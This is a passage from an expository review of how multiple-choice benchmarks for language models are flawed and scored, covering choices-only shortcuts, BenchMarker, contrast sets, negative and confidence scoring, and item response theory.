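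The researchers tested three explanations. To test for memorisation, they kept the question but replaced all four choices with copies of the gold answer, so that only a model that remembered the correct letter could beat chance. The models almost never did. Next, they showed one choice at a time and asked whether it was correct. On ARC and MMLU the models did worse this way than when they saw all four choices, which suggests that they were comparing the choices and not just reacting to a telltale word. Finally, the researchers had the models make up a question to fit the choices and then answer it. They examined 43 cases in which LLaMA-2's question made sense and led it to the gold answer, and in 42% of these it had the same meaning as the real question. They concluded that the models could sometimes work out the missing question, but that this did not explain all of their success.

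The 2025 paper proposes several safeguards against shortcuts. One is to write all the choices in the same way, with the same writer or model producing the gold answer and the distractors. A later example shows how this can help, though it covers only one question and doesn't test the method. An ARC question asks what would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, one that gives off heat, and the choices are a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Given only the choices, Gemini 2.5 Pro found the answer by picking the one item that doesn't belong in a kitchen. When researchers replaced the car engine with a gas stove, the shortcut failed and the model chose the bottle.

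Another safeguard is a contrast set, which consists of pairs of questions with the same choices but different answers. In the paper's example, one question asks what some aerosols block to lower temperatures, and the other asks what increases moisture. The choices for both are the sun and rain. A model that looks only at the choices will give the same answer twice and get one wrong.

Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, had already built such a set. They searched six commonsense datasets for pairs of questions in which each gold answer was close in meaning to one of the other question's distractors. This gave them 820 questions without any new writing. They then ranked 12 models on the original questions and on the contrast set, and the two rankings were very similar (Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders, was about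 0.9). Shortcuts did not seem to explain any model's rank. But the order would also have stayed the same if every model had relied on shortcuts to a similar degree, so the result is better evidence for the ranking than for the scores.

A benchmark can pass the choices-only test and still be flawed. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) had already made this point in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*. They planted trivial patterns in a language dataset so that the patterns were visible only in the complete input. Models given part of the input failed, while a model given all of it could get a perfect score from the pattern alone.

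### Is it cheating to guess the question?

The 2025 paper treats better-than-chance accuracy without the stem as a sign that shortcuts may exist. Three months later, two of its authors qualified this in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025), which tested 12 newer models on ARC, MMLU and SuperGPQA. All 12 scored well above chance without the stem, and GPT-5 got 55.7% on ARC. Letting the models reason first improved these scores in only 15 of the 36 pairings of model and dataset.

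The researchers then read 180 records of the models' written reasoning on ARC. In some, the models used shallow tricks, such as picking 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often, they recalled facts, ruled out choices that were false in themselves or tried to guess the missing question. The guessed question matched the real one 83% of the time when the model picked the gold answer, but only 9% of the time when it picked a wrong one.

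BenchMarker builds on this distinction. In one example, the choices are a soda can, a Styrofoam plate, motor oil and medicine. A model might pick the can because it is the only drink, which requires no relevant knowledge. Or it might infer from the other three, which are hard to recycle, that the question is about recycling, and pick the can for the right reason. To separate these cases, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet each answer from the choices alone and then guess the question. A judge compares the guess with the real question. BenchMarker reports a shortcut only if the models find the gold answer but guess a different question, as decided by majority vote among the three.

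This greatly reduces the number of suspect questions:

| Benchmark | Solved without the stem | Reported as a shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| PIQA | 88% | 20% |
| HellaSwag | 84% | 14% |
| TruthfulQA | 83% | 6% |
| ARC | 55% | 6% |
| SocialIQA | 52% | 23% |
| MMLU | 49% | 9% |

If the smaller figures are right, the usual choices-only test greatly exaggerates the problem. However, a matching question is weaker evidence of honest reasoning than it seems, because a model could pick the soda can as the odd one out and then make up a recycling question to justify its choice. A question written to fit the correct answer is more likely to resemble the real one than a question written to fit a distractor, so some of the gap between 83% and 9% would appear even if the models were only rationalising. The reasoning records passed several checks. When the researchers planted odd choices, such as a duplicate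 of the correct answer, the models either mentioned them or changed their answer. The researchers still call the records only "soft evidence". The human check on BenchMarker does not settle the matter either, because people judged whether two questions matched, not how the model found its answer.

Leakage could also make shortcuts look rarer than they are. Almost half of TruthfulQA is online, and a model that had memorised the benchmark might use the choices to reproduce the question. BenchMarker would then misclassify memorisation as reasoning. Leakage cannot fully explain the fall, since HellaSwag's figure also fell steeply even though almost none of its questions were found online. In the October study, no guessed question exactly matched the original.

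Other researchers think it is a problem if a model can answer correctly without seeing the question, however it does so. Chandak and colleagues regard this as a basic limit of any test that asks a model to tell right answers from wrong ones. Cho, So and Lee (2026), in *Choices Speak Louder than Questions*, argue that the choices can influence a model's decision more than its understanding of the question does. They propose a score based on how much the question changes the probabilities the model assigns to the choices.

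They have a point. A model that works out the recycling question has shown that it knows something about recycling, and arguably more reasoning than the test required. But it has not shown that it can read the question it was supposed to answer, or that it could have named a recyclable object without a list. It would have picked the can from the same four choices even if the stem had asked which item is hazardous to pour down a drain. Guessing the question does little harm if the test is a rough measure of what a model knows, but it defeats the purpose of testing whether a model understands and answers what people ask. BenchMarker's lower figures are not reassuring for tests of that second kind.

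## Scoring rules, question difficulty and item response theory

Plain accuracy counts a wrong answer the same whether the model was guessing or certain, and a right answer the same whether every other model also got it or none did. A 2025 paper by Balepur and colleagues instead recommends scoring rules that account for a test-taker's uncertainty, and item response theory (IRT), which accounts for which models succeed on which questions.

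### What a wrong answer should cost

Under the usual form of negative marking, a right answer to a question with *N* choices earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 1/(*N* − 1), and abstaining earns 0. With four choices, a wrong answer loses a third of a point. A blind guess is right one time in four, so it earns ¼ × 1 − ¾ × ⅓ = 0 on average. Number-right scoring would give the same guess an average of a quarter of a point.

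Deducting 1/(*N* − 1) of a point for each wrong answer on an *N*-choice question does little about shortcuts. A model that can dismiss two of four choices because of their style, and guesses between the other two, scores ½ × 1 − ½ × ⅓ = ⅓ on average. Guessing raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right is above 1/*N*, so a model with even a faint clue has no reason to abstain. If no model abstains, negative marking cannot change a ranking, because a model with accuracy *A* scores (*NA* − 1)/(*N* − 1), which rises with *A*. A heavier penalty would give models a reason to abstain. If a wrong answer loses a full point, for example, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 50%.

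Confidence scoring asks the model how sure it is. In one version, an answer given with low confidence earns 1 point if right and 0 if wrong, medium confidence earns 2 or loses 2, and high confidence earns 3 or loses 6. If the chance of being right is *p*, the average scores are *p*, 4*p* − 2 and 9*p* − 6. A model does best by declaring medium confidence when *p* is between 2/3 and 4/5 and high confidence when it is above 4/5, so overstating its confidence lowers its average score. In another version, the model gives a probability for every choice, and its score depends on how close these probabilities are to the truth.

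In elimination scoring, the model crosses out choices it believes are wrong. It earns the share of distractors it removes, or nothing if it also removes the gold answer. A model that knows only that heat is neither a fuel nor a kind of matter would earn two thirds of a point on the science question. However, crossing out two of the four choices at random earns a third of a point on average, which is more than a blind guess earns under plain accuracy. A stricter variant takes off a full point for removing the gold answer, so random crossing-out averages 0.

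Schools rarely use such rules, partly because they make students anxious. Balepur and colleagues think it is fine to stress a language model.

### The rules tried on 31 models

In *Check The Scoreboard* (2026), the three authors and other colleagues tested these rules on 31 models, with 1,000 questions each from ARC, MMLU and SuperGPQA. They added a rule called answer until correct, in which the model hears that its answer was wrong and tries again, and earns less with each attempt. They then compared the ranking under each rule with the ordinary ranking, using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical orders. Rewording the instructions can also reorder models, so the researchers included that and two other trivial changes for comparison. These are the results on ARC:

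| Change to the test | Correlation with the ordinary ranking |
|---|---|
| Numbers instead of letters | 0.98 |
| Choices shuffled | 0.96 |
| Three levels of confidence | 0.95 |
| Negative marking | 0.94 |
| Instructions reworded | 0.93 |
| A probability for each choice | 0.86 |
| Answer until correct | 0.86 |
| Elimination, with or without a penalty | 0.80 |

Negative marking changed the ranking no more than rewording the instructions did. The arithmetic above explains why. GPT-5 got 93.8% of the MMLU questions right under ordinary scoring, which would become 0.917 under negative marking if it never abstained. Its actual score was 0.920. OpenAI's models rarely abstained, while Cohere's Command-R+ abstained more than any other model. Its ordinary accuracy of 75.1% would have become 0.668 without abstentions, but it scored 0.618, probably because it abstained on questions where guessing would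 have raised its score.

The larger changes are harder to interpret. The researchers take them as evidence that the other rules test different abilities, such as knowing how sure to be. But part of the reordering may come from models mishandling an unfamiliar format, the same kind of trouble GPT-3 had with lettered choices. Llama 3.1 70B got 88.5% on ARC under ordinary scoring but exactly 0 when it had to give probabilities. A model that knows most of the answers could hardly do so badly unless it failed to report its probabilities in the required form. GLM-4.6 fell from 96.6% to 0.483 under the same rule.

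The study also compared how well the rules predict which models people prefer, using votes from LLM Arena, a site where users choose between models' responses. Answer until correct usually predicted these preferences best. On ARC, its ranking of OpenAI's models and the openly available ones correlated with the Arena's at 0.86, compared with 0.79 for plain accuracy. A variant in which the model reviews its own first answer reached 0.89. The researchers conclude that users value models that can correct themselves. This is plausible but not firmly established, because they ran each test once and picked the best of several rules. The Arena's votes are also the kind of rating that the 2025 paper described as hard to reproduce and easy to game.

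Ordinary accuracy on school science questions already ranked these models much as users did (0.79), even though users seldom ask multiple-choice questions. This weakens the objection that the format is too far from everyday use to show which model serves people better.

Answer until correct also takes a lot of computation. On SuperGPQA, the median input to a model rose from about 1,600 tokens (words or pieces of words) to about 45,700. The method doesn't deter guessing either, since a test-taker who picks at random among four choices, without repeating any, averages half a point if given enough attempts.

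### How item response theory weighs a question

Suppose ten models take a test and only one of them solves a certain question. If it is the best model, the question is probably just hard. If it is the worst, something is probably wrong with the question, such as an incorrect gold answer. The success rate is 10% in both cases, so it cannot be used to distinguish a hard question from a flawed one. Balepur and colleagues use this contrast to argue for IRT, which estimates the models' abilities and the questions' properties together from the whole pattern of right and wrong answers.

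In the common two-parameter version, the probability that a model answers a question correctly is

*p* = 1/(1 + exp(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

Here *θ* is the model's ability and *b* is the question's difficulty, on the same scale. When the two are equal, the model has an even chance of answering correctly. The discrimination, *a*, sets how quickly that chance rises with ability. On a question with difficulty 1 and discrimination 2, a model with ability 0 has a 12% chance and one with ability 2 has an 88% chance. If the discrimination is 0.5, the chances are 38% and 62%, so the answer is much weaker evidence of which model is stronger. If it is −2, the weaker model has the 88% chance. The question that only the best model solves would get a high difficulty and a positive discrimination, and the one that only the worst solves would get a negative discrimination.

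A single surprising success is weak evidence in a multiple-choice test, because even the worst model guesses right a quarter of the time. IRT therefore needs answers from many models before a negative value means much. Some versions add a third parameter for guessing, so that the probability of a correct answer never falls below, say, 25%.

Under the two-parameter model, each right answer counts towards a language model's estimated ability in proportion to the question's discrimination. *Position* (2025), a paper on what AI evaluations measure, points out that two language models with the same accuracy can therefore get different ability estimates. This is an advantage if the highly weighted questions are good.

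### From a reading test to several skills

Boyd-Graber had applied IRT to a leaderboard before the 2025 paper. *Evaluation Examples Are Not Equally Informative* (Rodriguez, Barrow et al., 2021), on which he was the last author, analysed 1.9 million responses by 161 systems to 11,873 questions from SQuAD 2.0. SQuAD 2.0 is a later version of the reading test that Boyd-Graber and Börschinger had examined, and neither version is multiple-choice.

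The researchers tested whether IRT ranks systems more reliably than accuracy does. They drew two separate samples of questions, ranked the systems on each, and measured how well the two rankings agreed. Rankings by IRT ability agreed better than rankings by accuracy at every sample size, though the researchers call the improvement modest. The improvement was largest when the samples were small.

They also simulated an evaluation in which the organiser can mark only some of the answers. A question is most informative about a system's ability when it discriminates well and the system has an even chance of getting it right. The information it provides is *a*²*p*(1 − *p*), where *a* is the question's discrimination and *p* is the system's probability of answering correctly, and this is greatest at *p* = ½. With small samples, choosing questions by information, by discrimination, or by discrimination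 and difficulty together gave better rankings than choosing at random. Choosing the most difficult questions gave worse rankings than choosing at random, presumably because a question that every system gets wrong does not help to rank them.

To test whether IRT finds faulty questions, the researchers read 60 questions, ten from each of six groups. Questions with negative discrimination were wrong or flawed much more often than those in most of the other groups. The question with the most negative discrimination asked why demand for rentals had decreased, and its gold answer was that demand for higher-quality housing had increased. But the sample was small, and the three people who judged the questions agreed only modestly (Krippendorff's α was 0.34, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

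A single ability score can hide differences in what models are good at. In 2024, Maharshi Gor, Boyd-Graber and colleagues published CAIMIRA, a method that estimates several skills for each test-taker, and used it to compare 155 people with about 70 AI systems on quiz questions. People were better at working out answers from indirect clues, while the strongest language models were better at retrieving specific facts. Balepur and colleagues hope similar methods can identify the topics or types of reasoning that models struggle with in multiple-choice tests. But these quiz questions have no answer choices either, so neither study shows how well IRT accounts for guessing and shortcuts.

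### Keeping a test hard

In the 2025 paper, IRT is mainly a way to address saturation. A benchmark is saturated if all its questions have low difficulty and low discrimination. If only some do, researchers can keep the others as a harder subset. They can also drop questions with negative discrimination, which are probably faulty.

An example from Rodriguez and colleagues shows why the spread of difficulty matters. Suppose a third of the questions have difficulties from 0 to 1, a third from 2 to 3 and a third from 6 to 7, and the leading system has an ability of 4. A challenger will not reliably beat it until its own ability passes 6, because no questions have difficulties between 3 and 6. Accuracy could look normal while real progress went undetected. Filtering cannot fill such a gap because, as Balepur and colleagues acknowledge, it produces no new questions.

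Boyd-Graber and his co-authors distinguish two kinds of difficulty in new questions. Obscure questions require rare knowledge, like the one about the band on the *SpongeBob* poster. Adversarial questions are easy for people but hard for models, such as one asking how many non-pet characters live in SpongeBob's neighbourhood. GPT-4o answered four, which would be right if SpongeBob's pet snail counted. Anyone who has seen the cartoon can spot that mistake, but only an expert can tell whether a model failed an obscure question through ignorance or bad reasoning. They therefore prefer adversarial questions for diagnosing errors, though they think obscure ones are useful for studying how people can supervise systems that know more than they do.

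Writing good adversarial questions is difficult, so Balepur and colleagues suggest turning the work into a game. The questions also have to stay easy for people and hard for models as the models improve. AdvScore, a measure that Yoo Yeon Sung, Boyd-Graber and colleagues published in 2025, checks this by using IRT to compare people's and models' chances of answering the same questions correctly. It requires human test-takers, so it is more expensive than testing models alone.

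Tests that rely on obscure questions have not stayed hard for long. When Phan and colleagues introduced Humanity's Last Exam in January 2025, the best model scored 8%. In November 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with tools. Most of the exam's questions call for a short written answer, so removing the choices did not keep it hard either. It is uncertain whether adversarial questions would have stayed hard longer, since they target weaknesses of current models that developers can train away.

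### Separating models for the wrong reason

A question can separate strong models from weak ones without testing what its writers intended. In 2021, *Comparing Test Sets with Item Response Theory*, by Vania, Htut and colleagues, fitted one IRT model to 29 datasets, using answers from 18 language models. Each language model was saved at five points in its training, which gave 90 sets of answers. For every question, they measured how steeply the chance of a correct answer rises with ability at the level of the best model. A steep rise means the question should help tell even better models apart.

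HellaSwag was among the three best datasets by this measure. Yet every HellaSwag question in the BenchMarker sample had writing flaws, and models could answer most of them without the stem. If stronger models are better at exploiting a shortcut, the shortcut gives a question high discrimination. Vania and colleagues acknowledged that they had not evaluated whether the datasets test the skills they are meant to test. Their version of IRT also allowed only positive discrimination, so it could not have flagged questions that weaker models answered correctly more often than stronger ones.

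BenchMarker provides more direct evidence. Balepur and colleagues fitted IRT to their 12 benchmarks and found that questions with shortcuts or writing flaws tended to have higher difficulty and discrimination than the others. Following the 2025 paper's advice to keep questions that score high on both could therefore increase the share of bad questions. Researchers would have to check the questions themselves before filtering.

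Filtering questions by discrimination could also change what a test covers. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) found that MMLU's mathematics subjects had some of the lowest discrimination, and high school government and politics had the highest. IRT usually assumes that one ability explains all the answers, but a model that is good at mathematics may be mediocre at other subjects. Filtering would then remove mathematics questions because they differ from the rest of the test, even if they are good questions.

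Vania and colleagues also found that datasets in which a model selects a phrase from a passage distinguished strong models from weak ones better than multiple-choice datasets did. They suggest this may be because selecting a phrase allows far more possible answers. The finding fits the case for constructed response, but it does not prove that phrase-selection datasets measure understanding better.

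### How many models it takes

Benchmarks often have thousands of questions and a few dozen models, unlike a school exam, which may have thousands of test-takers and a few dozen questions. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) examined how this affects IRT estimates. They simulated models' answers using realistic values from six benchmarks and checked how well four methods of fitting IRT worked across 18,000 conditions. The older methods could become impractical on large benchmarks, while the faster ones could give unreliable rankings and question estimates when there were few models or when the models' abilities did not follow a bell curve. Both 2021 studies used one of the four methods, variational inference.

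With enough models, difficulty estimates can be very stable. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) split 1,000 models at random into two halves and used each half to estimate the difficulty of all 14,042 MMLU questions. The two sets of estimates correlated at 0.99. But the 1,000 models came from only 50 combinations of model family and size, so both halves probably contained many closely related models, and the estimates might not hold for a new kind of model. Few leaderboards include that many models. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026) found that on a standard leaderboard of 12 models, IRT could reliably distinguish only a small fraction of the pairs.

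IRT looks more useful for finding wrong gold answers. Land audited 20,986 questions using 114 models, checking whether stronger models were more or less likely to choose each gold answer. Of the 200 most suspicious questions, 95% had a wrong gold answer, excluding those that were a matter of opinion. A much simpler method, flagging questions where the ten best models disagree with the gold answer, reached 91.5%. With only seven models, IRT's precision on the 100 most suspicious questions fell to 71%, and simple disagreement did slightly better.

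These percentages depend on GPT-5.4, which decided which gold answers were wrong and may share other strong models' mistakes. They are also weak evidence about ordinary knowledge tests, because most of the questions required a model to pick the best of several responses, and only 32 of the 874 that IRT flagged came from the science and mathematics benchmarks. The method can't distinguish a wrong gold answer from a good question with a distractor that stronger models tend to choose, so a person still has to read the flagged questions before anyone deletes them.
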